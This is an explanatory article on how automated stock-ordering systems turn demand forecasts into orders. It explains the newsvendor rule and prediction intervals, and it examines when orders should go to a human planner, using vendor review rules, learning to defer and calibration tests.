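# Human review of uncertain forecasts in automated stock ordering

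## How an automated ordering system turns a forecast into an order

Automated replenishment is the use of software to decide when a business should reorder an item it already carries, and how much to order. Supermarkets, online retailers and manufacturers use it because they carry far more items than their staff could order by hand. Each distinct product, such as a 500 g pack of one brand of pasta, is a stock-keeping unit (SKU). For each SKU in each shop or warehouse, the software forecasts demand, checks the stock and proposes an order quantity, called the recommendation.

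Some recommended orders go straight to the supplier. Others wait for a planner, who may be a store manager, a buyer or a head-office merchant, and who can accept or change the quantity. Raising or lowering it is called an override. The usual reason for keeping a planner is that people sometimes know things that aren't in the data, such as roadworks outside the shop. Many firms ask planners to review the orders whose forecasts look most uncertain. Planners may then catch the software's errors or replace good orders with worse ones, depending partly on what the recommendation already contains.

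### From sales records to demand

An automated ordering system starts with past sales. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry in a contest where entrants placed weekly orders for 599 combinations of grocery product and store. Each entrant received about three years of weekly sales. About 43% of the weekly records showed no sales, and in 10.6% of them the product was out of stock. Zero sales are evidence of low demand only if the product was on the shelf.

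When a product sells out, sales records miss any further demand, which is called censored demand. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 a.m., having sold 100 when customers wanted 200. The paper's data come from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. Restocking at 6 a.m. usually brought the stockout rate below 2%, but the rate climbed to 26% by 8 p.m., so the records understate evening demand most. A forecasting model trained on the raw sales produced forecasts that were 7.37% too low overall and 11.46% too low for the fast sellers. A low forecast leads to a small order, another early stockout and another low sales figure, which keeps the next forecast low.

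There are two common ways to correct sales data for periods when a product was out of stock. Szabłowski blanked out those weeks so the model didn't learn from them. Wang and colleagues estimated the missing sales hour by hour, which brought the overall error close to zero. Their method was less reliable for slow sellers, and one version left those forecasts 7.78% too high. A forecast based on corrected data can be higher than any recent sales figure, which may puzzle a planner who sees only the sales column.

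### Lead time and the spread of demand

Suppose that, after these repairs, demand for the pasta in one shop averages 50 packs a week. The standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical week strays from the average, is about 14. The shop orders once a week, and the lead time, which is how long the supplier takes to deliver, is also a week.

The shop can next order in seven days, and those goods arrive seven days after that. Until then, it can sell only what it has in stock, what is already on its way and what it orders today. The target stock therefore has to cover 14 days of demand, which is the lead time plus the interval between orders. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts of items that sell irregularly, bases its ordering policy on the same sum, as do most textbook systems.

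Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) set out the standard calculation in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. Average demand grows in proportion to the number of weeks, so it is 100 packs over two weeks. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of weeks, because strong and weak weeks partly cancel, so over two weeks it is 14 times the square root of 2, or about 20 packs. This holds if the weeks are independent. Szabłowski points out that forecast errors often are not, since a forecast that is too low this week tends to be too low next week as well. In the extreme case, nothing cancels and the standard deviation is 28 packs.

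### Quantiles, prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The system now has a forecast distribution for the two weeks, centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 20. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped), these two numbers fully determine it.

A quantile is a level that demand will stay at or below with a given probability. For example, demand exceeds the 0.75 quantile one time in four. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. The usual 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile. For the pasta, this interval is 67 to 133 packs.

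People in the trade often call a prediction interval a confidence interval, and Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that some textbooks did the same. He prefers to distinguish the terms, because a confidence interval normally describes a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run average, while a prediction interval describes a value that has yet to occur. The software company Minitab, in *Types of confidence intervals used for prediction*, makes the same distinction between a range for the mean response and a range for a single response.

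A confidence interval for average demand can be much narrower than a prediction interval for demand in a single period. If the shop has records for 100 comparable two-week periods, their average has a standard error of 20 divided by the square root of 100, which is 2, so a 90% confidence interval for average demand runs from 97 to 103. More records would narrow that interval further, but they would not narrow the prediction interval much below 67 to 133, because demand would still vary from one period to the next. A planner who mistook 97 to 103 for the likely range of demand would think an order of 113 excessive.

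All of this assumes the stated spread is accurate. Chatfield warned that prediction intervals tend to be too narrow, mainly because the model may be wrong or conditions may change after the data end.

### The newsvendor rule

If the shop stocks the average, 100, it will run short half the time. The standard way to choose a stock level is the newsvendor model, named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The model uses the underage cost, which is the loss on each unit that a customer wanted and the shop did not have, and the overage cost, which is the loss on each unit left over.

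Let the underage cost be 3 and the overage cost 1, and think of adding packs to the order one at a time. An extra pack saves 3 if demand reaches it and costs 1 if demand does not. It is worth adding as long as three times the chance that someone wants it exceeds the chance that nobody does. The two sides balance when the chance of its being wanted has fallen to 25%, which is the 0.75 quantile. In general:

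quantile to order = underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost) = 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

The 0.75 quantile of a normal curve lies 0.674 standard deviations above the average. For the pasta, this gives 100 + 0.674 × 20, or about 113 packs. The 13 packs above the average are the safety stock.

Now take a second product with the same average and the same costs but erratic demand, with a standard deviation of 60.

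| | Steady product | Erratic product |
|---|---|---|
| Average demand | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 60 |
| 90% prediction interval | 67 to 133 | 1 to 199 |
| Order by the newsvendor rule | about 113 | about 140 |
| Safety stock | 13 | 40 |
| Chance that demand exceeds the order | 25% | 25% |

The forecast for the erratic product is close to useless for predicting sales. The order of 140 is still right given those costs, because it already allows for the uncertainty. A rule that sends orders to a planner because the forecast interval is wide therefore picks out uncertain forecasts rather than bad orders.

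Suppose a planner sees that the erratic product has an average demand of 100 packs and a recommended order of 140, and trims the order to 100. The chance of running out doubles from 25% to 50%. Expected unmet demand rises from 9 packs to 24, while expected leftover stock falls from 49 to 24. If each pack short costs 3 and each pack left over costs 1, the expected cost rises by about a quarter, from about 76 to 96. The trim removes protection against running out without correcting any error. It may still look like an improvement, because staff can see the smaller stock in the back room but have no record of the lost sales.

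Uncertainty can also lower the order. If the costs are reversed, as for a cheap sandwich that the shop must throw away at night, the rule gives the 0.25 quantile and the erratic product's order drops to 60. If the costs are equal, the safety stock is zero. Szabłowski's contest charged 1.0 for a lost sale and 0.2 for a unit held over to the next week, which gives a quantile of 0.833.

Many firms never write such costs down. *ORPR* (2025), a comparison of ordering methods at the Chinese retailer JD.com, describes a live system that uses targets for the in-stock rate and stock turnover in each product category. A service target still implies a ratio between the costs. For example, aiming to meet all demand in 95% of periods amounts to treating a missed sale as 19 times as costly as an unsold unit.

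The rule assumes a single period with no stock carried forward. Unsold pasta will sell next week, so its overage cost is only the cost of storage and tied-up money. The normal curve is also a simplification. For the erratic product, it implies an almost 5% chance of negative demand, though counting those cases as zero does not change the 0.75 quantile. Szabłowski says that retail forecast errors are rarely normal, especially for items that sell only occasionally, and recommends taking quantiles from the data instead.

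His own entry used a shortcut to estimate the spread, multiplying the square root of the forecast by the same constant for all 599 pairs. Two products with the same forecast therefore got the same safety stock, even if demand for one was much more erratic. The entry still won, with a total cost 13.2% below the contest's benchmark policy. But orders from a system built this way allow for uncertainty correctly only on average, so a planner might have good reason to add stock for an unusually erratic product.

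### From target stock to purchase order

The 113 packs are a target, and the system recommends ordering the difference between that target and the shop's inventory position. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) gives the usual definition of inventory position as stock on hand plus stock on order, minus anything owed to customers. If the shop has 35 packs on the shelf and 40 on a lorry, its position is 75 and the recommendation is 38. If the supplier ships in cases of 12 and the system rounds up, the recommendation becomes 48. When the position is already above the target, the recommendation is zero, as Szabłowski reports for many of his pairs.

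The recommendation then has to become a real order. Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, a guide to its supply chain software, calls this step firming and describes three ways to do it. A planner can select orders by hand, the system can firm every order dated within a set window, or a scheduled job can firm orders that match a query, such as those below a certain value. The last two methods let a company release routine orders automatically and leave the rest to a person.

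A planner can also step in much earlier, and the effect depends on where.

One way a reviewer can change the order is to change the forecast. Raising the pasta forecast from 100 to 120 raises the target to about 133 if the spread stays at 20. It is unclear whether the spread should stay the same. Chatfield lists as an unsolved problem that there is no agreed way to adjust the prediction interval when someone adjusts a forecast by judgement.

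People can also change the inputs to the calculation. The manual for Oracle's retail planning software has separate procedures for overriding safety stock, service levels and the number of selling days. Workday, which makes business software, has a field that raises or lowers average daily usage by a percentage before the system computes the reorder point, the stock level that triggers an order. Its formula multiplies adjusted usage by the sum of the lead time and a target number of days of stock, then adds safety stock. With seven days for each, the pasta's reorder point is again 113, and raising usage by 10% makes it 123. A changed setting stays in the calculation until somebody resets it, so it can outlast the reason for the change.

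The last place a person can make a change is the order itself. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines a European supermarket chain where one person per product group in each store confirms or changes each proposed order. Overriding an order affects one delivery. If a planner cuts the pasta order from 38 to 20, next week's inventory position is 18 packs lower than it would have been, and the system adds those 18 packs to its next proposal. A planner who believes that demand has fallen has to keep cutting orders or change the forecast.

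### The four outcomes of review

Bad recommendations often come from wrong inputs, not from uncertainty alone. In some of the supply chains that Baek and colleagues simulated, shipments went missing, but the ordering formula kept counting them as stock in transit. If the pasta lorry's 40 packs had been lost this way, the right order would have been 78, but the system would still have recommended 38. The demand forecast would have been sound and its interval no wider than usual, so a review rule based only on the interval would have let the order through.

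A recommendation can also be bad because the calculation leaves out a cost. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analysed 19,417 item-store combinations in a supermarket chain and found that store managers regularly moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The system did not account for the labour of handling deliveries, so orders that looked fine by its own measure suited the staff unpacking them less well.

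The fair test of a recommendation is whether the order was sensible given what was known on the day, and a single result is little evidence either way. A stockout does not make a recommendation bad, because demand exceeds a target set at the 0.75 quantile in a quarter of all periods by design.

With this in mind, a recommendation is either good or bad, and it goes out either unchanged or changed.

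| | Left alone | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendation | A sound order goes out | Usually a harmful override |
| Bad recommendation | A missed error | A correction if the change helps, a harmful override if it does not |

The lower right cell is easy to misread because spotting an error and fixing it are separate skills. Suppose the system recommends ordering 140 packs of the erratic product, but a rival shop has just opened and demand turns out to be 60. The recommended order would leave 80 packs over, at a cost of 80. A planner who correctly foresees the slump but cuts the order to 30 leaves demand for 30 packs unmet, at a cost of 90, which is worse than leaving the order unchanged.

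Measuring harmful overrides requires the original recommendation, the final order and later customer demand. Firms that save the recommendation before anyone edits it have the first two. Demand is harder to measure, especially when the override cut the order. After an increase, the shelf is usually full, so sales equal demand and an analyst can work out what the smaller order would have sold. But a cut may leave the shelf empty, and sales then give only a minimum for demand in the cases where the cut may have done harm.

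*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* reports one set of 3,901 order proposals in which store staff made 842 cuts. Of those cuts, 154 (18%) were followed by a stockout before the next delivery could arrive. Some of the stockouts would have happened anyway, and the cut only made them earlier and larger. A stockout also doesn't prove that the cut lost money. If a missed sale costs 3 and an unsold pack costs 1, cutting ten packs and missing two sales costs 6 but saves 8 on packs that would have gone unsold. The researchers therefore had to estimate the lost sales from their own forecast before they could price them.

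A log of overrides doesn't include the errors that review missed, which are among the orders nobody changed, including those no planner saw. Suppose a firm's log shows 100 overrides, of which 60 improved the order. Review caught most of the bad recommendations if there were 70 in all, but fewer than one in ten if there were 700, and the log would be the same in either case. To tell which is true, the firm also has to follow up a sample of the unchanged orders, preferably a random one that includes orders released automatically. It also needs an independent standard for what a better order would have been. A planner's second opinion is a weak standard because the planner's judgement is part of what the firm is trying to test.

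## The rules that send an order to a planner, and what they select

The review rule determines whether an order goes out automatically or waits for a planner, and the orders that wait make up the review queue. According to the large software companies' manuals, their rules mostly select orders by size, by how far a figure has changed since last time, or by whether somebody has put the product on a list, rather than by how uncertain the forecast is.

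### Limits and lists

SAP's *Release Profile* describes one of the older ordering systems from SAP, a German business software company. A retailer sets upper or lower limits on the value or quantity of a proposed order, and somebody has to manually release any order that breaks a limit. The retailer can also list products, categories or locations that always need manual release, and SAP suggests listing new products, new locations and products that are hard to forecast. The system therefore accounts for forecast uncertainty through a label that somebody has attached to the product, which stays the same however wide or narrow that week's forecast interval is.

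General purchasing software can use an even simpler rule. ServiceNow's *Purchase requisition auto-order* describes a single cutoff on the total value of a request, above which staff have to create the order themselves.

These rules can delay far more items than they select. SAP's *Manual Release of Order Proposals* explains that a proposal can go out only when all its items are cleared. If each proposal has 30 items and the rule holds 5% of items at random, nearly four in five proposals will contain at least one held item. SAP's *Order Proposal Management* says the component has no workflow for held proposals, so the retailer has to arrange who reviews them and by when.

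SAP's software for spare parts has a longer list of 31 tests, set out in *DRP Approval Rules*. DRP stands for distribution requirements planning, the step that proposes the orders. Twenty-one of the tests apply when the proposed orders first come up for approval in bulk, and the rest apply after a planner makes changes or at release. Some are limits on value. Others point to a likely fault, such as a part the manufacturer has recalled, a delivery that would fall during the supplier's shutdown, or a stock record that somebody has marked as inaccurate. None of the ready-made tests measures forecast uncertainty, though a firm can add its own.

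A rule that sends an order to a planner when its stock record is marked as inaccurate could stop orders distorted by missing shipments, like those that Baek and colleagues simulated. A rule based on the forecast interval would let those orders through. The stock rule works only if somebody has already noticed the problem and set the marker.

### Departures from earlier figures

The spare-parts software also checks the forecast before the ordering step. According to SAP's *Forecast Approval*, the system compares each new forecast with the previous one and approves it if the difference is below a set limit. Otherwise, a planner either approves the forecast or changes the model's settings and runs the model again.

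A rule that holds an order for review when its forecast has changed by more than a set percentage since the previous one should stop a sudden jump, such as one a mistyped sales figure might cause, but it will not stop slow drift. With a limit of 15%, a forecast that rises by 10% a month passes every time and has more than doubled after eight months. The rule also holds forecasts that changed for a good reason.

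Oracle's *Predefined Demand Planning Exceptions* lists eleven ready-made alerts for demand planners, none of which holds an order. Nine fire when two figures differ by more than 20%, such as this year's sales and last year's, or the marketing department's forecast and the agreed company forecast. The last comparison is useful because a gap between two departments' forecasts suggests that one department knows something the other doesn't.

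The other two alerts fire when the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of past misses relative to actual sales, exceeds 0.4, or 40%. This is the closest of Oracle's measures to forecast uncertainty, but it covers only past forecasts, and small misses on slow sellers produce large percentage errors. If the forecast was two units and the shop sold one, the error is 100%.

MAPE also treats misses that cancel out in the same way as misses that all point in one direction. Tracking signals tell them apart. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model* gives the simple version, which divides the sum of the forecast errors by their mean absolute deviation, the average size of the errors regardless of sign. D. W. Trigg published a smoothed version in 1964 that gives recent errors more weight:

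E(now) = α × error + (1 − α) × E(previous)

M(now) = α × size of error + (1 − α) × M(previous)

tracking signal = E / M

The error is actual demand minus the forecast, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly old errors fade. Suppose the pasta forecast misses by 20 packs every period and α is 0.2. If the misses alternate between too high and too low, the forecast is noisy but not biased, and the signal settles within about 0.11 of zero. If demand is always 20 packs above the forecast, the forecast has a bias that somebody could fix, and the signal climbs towards 1. Starting from zero, with M already at 20, the signal passes 0.5 only in the fourth period.

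Tracking signals are still used, but not always to select orders for review. SAP's *Trigg's Tracking Signal* describes a system that counts how often the signal exceeds a threshold and can then start an automatic search for a better forecasting model, without sending the order to a planner.

### Approving everything

Some systems require a person to approve every order. In Oracle's *Inventory Planning Optimization-Inventory Optimization*, the manual for its retail planning software, automatic approval covers only the replenishment policies, meaning the reorder point and the level up to which the system restocks. A user approves the purchase orders and the transfers between locations. The retailer can avoid this step by sending only the policies to its merchandising system, which then generates the orders. Both the policies and the orders can then go through without anybody reviewing them.

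Even where planners must approve everything, they can do so without reading each item. Oracle's screen for policies has a button that approves all those matching the current filter. Microsoft has a similar button for planned orders, which releases the whole list regardless of which orders the planner has ticked. Microsoft warns that careless use of release by query can create huge numbers of unwanted orders.

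Some systems also check planners' changes. SAP's *DRP Approval* describes a limit on how much a planner can change a proposed spare-parts order before the change goes to a manager. Oracle's software lists overrides that would leave a location overstocked or understocked, and the user can dismiss the warning or restore the system's quantity. These checks may stop some harmful overrides, but they can also block a large correction that the planner was right to make.

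Vendors' statements about automation give little information on any of this. SAP's sales page *Maintain the balance between missed revenue potential and excess inventory* promises "a high level of efficiency and automation". *Business workflow*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that its software approves order requests automatically or flags them according to criteria the customer sets. AWS's *Configuring Auto Replenishment* does define a measure, the automation percentage, which is the share of requests that the software approves and releases without a user changing the quantity. A firm can raise that percentage by loosening its criteria, even if the orders are poor.

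### What "confidence" refers to

Microsoft's older forecasting tool calculates intervals. Its page on manual changes to a forecast describes a screen where the planner can see the "confidence interval" while overwriting the forecast. Microsoft uses the term here for the upper limit minus the lower. The page explains a 95% level as a 5% risk that the forecast will fall outside the range. Actual demand, rather than the forecast, may fall outside, so the usual trade term is "prediction interval". Microsoft's methods for releasing orders use dates and the properties of the order.

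A confidence score does appear as a review rule in a recent experimental system. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Flowr*, describe a set of AI agents, built on language models, that they tried out with a large supermarket chain. The instructions to the ordering agent tell it to flag a product for human review if any of three conditions holds:

- the forecast confidence is below 0.70
- no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80
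- demand is more than 40% above its four-week average

The instructions use the confidence score as an input but don't define it. It could be the chance that demand falls within some range, a score for past accuracy or a language model's own estimate, and a threshold of 0.70 would select different products in each case. Managers approve every order before it goes to the supplier, so the flag only affects which orders they look at more closely.

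The printed example shows why the label matters. According to Bandara and colleagues, the agent flagged two products because of uncertainty in the demand forecast. In the output, rice was flagged because its usual supplier had a reliability score of 0.71 and the alternative cost 10.9% more, and avocados were flagged because a promotion had raised demand to 52% above average. Neither was flagged for low forecast confidence, and the agent had already attributed the avocado spike to the promotion. The rice was also the most expensive of the eight orders and the avocados the cheapest, at $399. A limit on order value could have stopped the rice, but a limit low enough to stop the avocados would have stopped all eight orders.

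Supply chain managers rated the orders 4.7 out of 5 for correctness, completeness and usability. They judged how the orders looked before delivery, so the rating doesn't measure whether the flags picked out the bad ones.

### From Chow's rule to a test for review

The theory of when a machine should pass a case to a person goes back to machines that read printed characters. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should pass a letter to a clerk instead of naming it. If a wrong answer costs 20 times as much as having a clerk read the letter, the machine should pass it on whenever the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds 1/20, or 5%.

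In *Learning to shortcut and shortlist order fulfillment deciding*, Quanz, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) predicted whether IBM's order-fulfilment optimizer would split a customer's online order between several locations. They used 69,065 multi-item orders from a US retailer's 2013 holiday season, and their predictions were right about 94% of the time. The most confident predictions, which covered almost 60% of the orders, were right more than 99% of the time. Most of the errors were therefore in the remaining two-fifths of orders, which would go to the full optimizer.

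Quanz and colleagues define the right answer as whatever the optimizer decides, so their fallback can't be wrong. A planner, however, may make more mistakes than the system. If the system gets 30% of a product's orders wrong and a planner would get 35% wrong, Chow's rule can still send those orders to the planner, because it compares only the system's error rate with a fixed penalty for refusing.

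Learning to defer, a method that David Madras and colleagues named in 2018, corrects this by estimating the person's accuracy too. For each case, it compares the expected loss if the machine decides with the expected loss if the person does, and passes the case on only when the person is likely to do better by enough to justify asking. It learns this from past cases that record the machine's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer. A new ordering system has no such record, and an established one usually has planners' answers only for the orders they saw.

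The same reasoning gives a test for reviewing an order. When a planner looks at a recommendation, the final order may turn out better than the recommendation, worse, or no different. Let h be the chance that review helps and G the average gain when it does. Let d be the chance that review does harm and L the average loss when it does. If the planner changes nothing, review gains and loses nothing. The expected benefit is therefore h·G − d·L, and with c for the cost of the planner's time, review is worthwhile when

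h·G − d·L > c

Missed errors lower h, but they have no separate term in the formula because a bad order that the planner leaves alone costs the same as one that nobody reviewed. Review helps only when the recommendation is bad, the planner notices, and the new quantity is better. If 20% of recommendations are bad, and planners notice half of those and improve half of the orders they notice, h is only 0.05.

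The sizes of G and L matter as much as the chances. In the previous section, a planner trimmed the erratic product's order from 140 packs to 100. At the costs used there, the trim saves money whenever demand is below 110, which happens about 57% of the time. But it saves about 38 on average when it helps and loses about 94 when it harms, so it loses money overall. A planner who only counted how often the trims helped would think they were working.

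For example, a shop might sell hot sauce and bottled water. The hot sauce sells in bursts that nobody can explain, so its forecast interval is wide. The water sells steadily enough that its interval is narrow, but about one week in twenty, the planner knows about an event that isn't in the system's data, such as a fun run past the shop.

| | Hot sauce, wide interval | Bottled water, narrow interval |
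|---|---|---|
| Chance that review helps (h) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gain when it helps (G) | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that review harms (d) | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Loss when it harms (L) | 20 | 50 |
| Planner's time (c) | 1 | 1 |
| h·G − d·L − c | −2 | +8.5 |

Reviewing the hot sauce order gains 2 on average, loses 3 and takes time worth 1, for a net loss of 2. Reviewing the water order gains 10, loses 0.5 and takes time worth 1, for a net gain of 8.5. A rule based on interval width sends the sauce order to the planner and approves the water order without review, although only the water order is worth reviewing.

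The decision to review the sauce order depends on the harm term. If planners never made an order worse, d would be zero and reviewing the sauce would be worth +1, so a rule that ignores harmful overrides would send it to a planner. The result for the water is much less sensitive to the estimated chances, which nobody knows precisely. Review is still worthwhile if h falls from 0.05 to 0.01.

A high order value doesn't by itself make review worthwhile either. If the sauce were ten times as expensive, G and L would both be about 200 and the result would fall from −2 to −11. A limit on order value concentrates review on orders where mistakes are expensive, including the planner's own.

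### Two kinds of uncertainty

The hot sauce and the water differ in whether anybody can know more than the system does. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness that nobody can predict, and epistemic when more information would remove it. Review can help with epistemic uncertainty, but when the uncertainty is purely aleatoric, a planner can do no better than leave the order alone.

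Interval width adds the two together. Suppose a shop has sold one brand of pasta for years. It knows that average demand over two weeks is 100 packs, and the standard deviation of 20 is all randomness. A newly launched pasta also has a forecast of 100, but here the randomness has a standard deviation of only 12, and the system is unsure of the average itself, with a standard deviation of 16. If the two sources are independent, their squares add:

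12² + 16² = 144 + 256 = 400 = 20²

Both products therefore have a standard deviation of 20 and the same 90% interval, 67 to 133. A planner who knows how the new brand sold in a similar town could remove much of the uncertainty about its average. Removing all of that uncertainty would shrink the new brand's interval to about 80 to 120. The planner can't narrow the old brand's interval by learning more about it.

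Firms can try to measure the two parts separately. One way is to train several models on different samples of the data and compare their forecasts, which should differ most where the data are thin. But models trained on the same sales records lack the same facts. The records don't mention the fun run, so the forecasts can be close to each other and still badly wrong. Width doesn't reflect this missing information at all, because nothing in the system indicates that it is missing.

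The line between the two kinds also depends on what people know. The software treats an order for 60 cakes as random demand, but the baker who took the call has known about the wedding for a month. A review rule should send an order to a planner when that planner is likely to know something about it that isn't in the system. It may be cheaper to let planners pull an order out of the automatic stream when they have news than to have the software predict when they do.

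### How the measure of width fills the queue

A firm that does use width has to decide whether to measure it in units or as a percentage of the forecast. One product might have a forecast of 1,000 units and a 90% interval of 900 to 1,100, and another a forecast of 2 units and a 90% interval of 0 to 5. In units, the widths are 200 and 5, so the fast seller looks 40 times as uncertain. As percentages of the forecast, they are 20% and 250%, so the slow seller looks more than 12 times as uncertain. A cutoff of 50 units would therefore send only the fast seller to the planner, while a cutoff of 50% would send only the slow seller.

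The same pattern holds beyond these two products in a system like Szabłowski's contest entry, where the spread depends only on the square root of the forecast. Ranking orders by width in units sorts them from the highest forecast to the lowest, and ranking by relative width reverses the list. Either way, the queue would appear to be sorted by uncertainty but would actually be sorted by forecast sales volume.

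One way to choose between the measures is to estimate how much the shop would save if the planner knew future demand exactly. Under the newsvendor rule with costs of 3 and 1, the expected cost of a well-chosen order is about 1.27 times the standard deviation, and perfect knowledge would save all of it. That saving is about 77 for the fast seller and roughly 2 for the slow seller, if we treat the slow seller's demand as bell-shaped. If a review costs 1 in planner's time, a queue sorted by relative width fills up with orders for which even perfect knowledge would save barely more than the review costs.

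Differences in cost per unit can reverse the order again. If the slow seller is a television whose costs per unit are 50 times as high, perfect knowledge would save about 97, so the television belongs ahead of the fast seller. Width in units times the cost of each unit of error is therefore a better guide than either plain measure. It is still only an upper limit on what review can gain, because it treats all the randomness as something the planner could find out.

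### When the planner can't see everything

Under the rule so far, an order qualifies for review if its expected benefit, h·G − d·L, exceeds c. But suppose 400 of today's orders qualify and the planner has two hours, enough to review 40 at three minutes each. The planner should review the 40 with the highest expected benefit, which raises the threshold from c to the expected benefit of the fortieth order. If that is 6, an order with an expected benefit of 4 goes out without review, even though 4 exceeds c.

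If some reviews take longer than others, the planner should rank orders by the benefit of review per minute. If reviewing an order has a benefit of 9.5 but takes ten minutes of phone calls, the benefit is 0.95 per minute. That order should rank below one whose review has a benefit of 4 and takes two minutes, because the second review gives 2 per minute.

Few firms know h and d well enough to do this, and it is easier to adjust a threshold until the queue is a manageable length. A higher threshold usually produces fewer alerts, according to Oracle's *Configure Exception Thresholds*, and the same threshold usually produces more alerts at a finer level of detail, according to Oracle's *Modify Demand Exceptions*. For example, if 100 products in a category have equal sales and each typically misses its forecast by 40%, independently of the others, the category total typically misses by only about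 4%. An alert set at 20% would fire often for single products and almost never for the category.

SAP's *Setting up Alerts for Forecast Accuracy* says that fixed rules can produce too many or too few alerts when the data vary. It recommends setting separate rules for each product segment, for example an alert at a 5% fall in sales for fast sellers and at a 20% fall for slow ones. SAP also offers a method that groups similar records and flags the outliers, but it treats every record as an outlier if there are fewer than 25.

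A fixed threshold for interval width has the same problem, since many intervals may widen at once before a holiday and overload the queue. Selecting the 40 widest intervals each day keeps the queue length steady, but it also fills the queue on days when no order is worth reviewing. Even if the planner would otherwise be idle, each of those reviews carries some chance of a harmful override.

### The case for using width

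Despite these faults, width has practical advantages as a review rule. A system that calculates safety stock from a forecast distribution already has the numbers needed to compute it. Width also requires no record of past overrides, so a firm can use it with its first ordering system, when it must choose a review rule without knowing h and d for any product. The firm may later be able to learn a better rule from planners' past changes.

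Interval width can also identify products with little history. A tracking signal or a MAPE limit needs past errors, and a product launched last week has none. A model trained on many products can still give it an interval, which ought to be wide. A rule that sends every new product to a planner would also select it, but would treat a new pack size of a familiar pasta the same as a product unlike anything the shop has sold. With intervals, the pasta's can be narrower from the start, and either product's can narrow as sales come in, so that the product leaves the queue without anyone having to remove it.

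Interval width is probably most useful for deciding which orders not to review. For the steady product in the previous section, with a standard deviation of 20, perfect knowledge of demand would save about 25 per order, compared with 76 for the erratic one. For a cheap item with a narrow interval, a review can cost more than it could save. This holds as long as the interval is about right, which firms can test against later sales. The bottled water's interval passes that test in nineteen weeks out of twenty, but in the twentieth the planner needs another way to stop the order.

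## Tests of whether forecast intervals can be trusted

A review rule that uses interval width depends on the widths being about right. If demand falls inside a product's "90%" intervals only 70% of the time, the forecasts are less certain than they appear, and the system will release orders that a planner should perhaps have seen. Researchers can test for this by comparing past intervals with what customers then bought.

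### Coverage, width and pinball loss

Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. Suppose the pasta's 90% interval is 67 to 133 packs in each of 20 periods, and demand falls inside it 16 times. Coverage is 80%, but this is weak evidence against the interval, because a correct 90% interval would have coverage of 80% or lower about one time in eight. The same coverage over 200 periods would be very unlikely to be bad luck. Few products have 200 comparable periods, so most tests pool many products.

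Good coverage on its own is easy to achieve. A forecaster could give nine products in ten a range from zero to a million packs, give the tenth a range that demand could never fall within, and achieve exactly 90% coverage. Tests therefore measure width too. If two methods both cover 90% of outcomes, but one's interval for the pasta is 66 packs wide and the other's is 100, the first method is more useful.

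Pinball loss scores a single quantile. For the 0.75 quantile, each pack by which demand exceeds the quantile adds 0.75 to the loss, and each pack by which demand falls short adds 0.25. The pasta's 0.75 quantile is 113, so demand of 133 gives a loss of 0.75 × 20 = 15, and demand of 93 gives a loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5. These losses are the newsvendor costs from the pasta example divided by four, so pinball loss is a sensible way to choose which system to base orders on.

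The pinball score is a poorer test of calibration, which is whether the stated probabilities are right. A sharp forecast with wrong probabilities can beat a vague one with correct probabilities. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on blood-glucose readings and found that ARIMA, a standard statistical method, had the best pinball score and the worst calibration. The paper measured calibration error as the average gap between the stated and actual probabilities at nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. If 75% of outcomes fall below the 0.7 quantile, the gap there is 0.05.

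Average coverage can also be correct while the intervals fail for one group of products. Suppose a firm's 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes on 900 products and 45% on the other 100. With one outcome per product, the intervals cover 855 + 45 = 900 of 1,000 outcomes, so overall coverage is 90%. If the 100 products have low coverage because their intervals are too narrow, a rule that sends the widest intervals to review first may also put them at the bottom of the queue. A firm that plans to automatically release the orders with the narrowest intervals should measure coverage on those orders separately.

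### The M competitions

Much of the older evidence comes from the M competitions, a series of forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* used the 1,001 series from the first contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share on the data used to fit the models, but much higher on the forecasts for most series and methods. A firm that checks its intervals against the sales history used to train the model will therefore probably overestimate their reliability.

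*Forecast Combination* (2016), a statistician's blog post, tested standard methods on the 3,003 series of the third contest. Exponential smoothing averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Its 80% intervals covered 75% of outcomes, and its 95% intervals covered 90%, so outcomes fell outside the 95% intervals twice as often as stated. ARIMA's 80% intervals covered 74%.

The fourth contest, M4, had 100,000 series, and its organisers asked for 95% intervals. Only 18 of the more than 50 entrants supplied them. The organisers reported that the two most accurate entries also had coverage close to 95%, so intervals that are too narrow, though common, are avoidable.

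*The M5 uncertainty competition* describes a contest to forecast nine quantiles for 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to company totals. The organisers ranked entries by pinball loss, so an entry's rank doesn't show how often actual sales fell within its forecast intervals. The entry described in *Approach to Estimate Uncertainty Distributions of Walmart Sales* (2021) came sixth of 909 overall and first for single products in single stores, the level at which shops order. It used a negative binomial distribution, which suits slow-selling products better than a bell curve because it gives a probability to each whole number of units, including zero.

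### Time-series foundation models

A time-series foundation model learns from a large, mixed collection of series and can then forecast a new series without further training. Adler and colleagues tested five of them on M5 data, which they grouped into 70 series by store and department. Calibration error was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the foundation models, 0.13 for ARIMA, and 0.11 for N-BEATS, a neural network trained on the data set itself.

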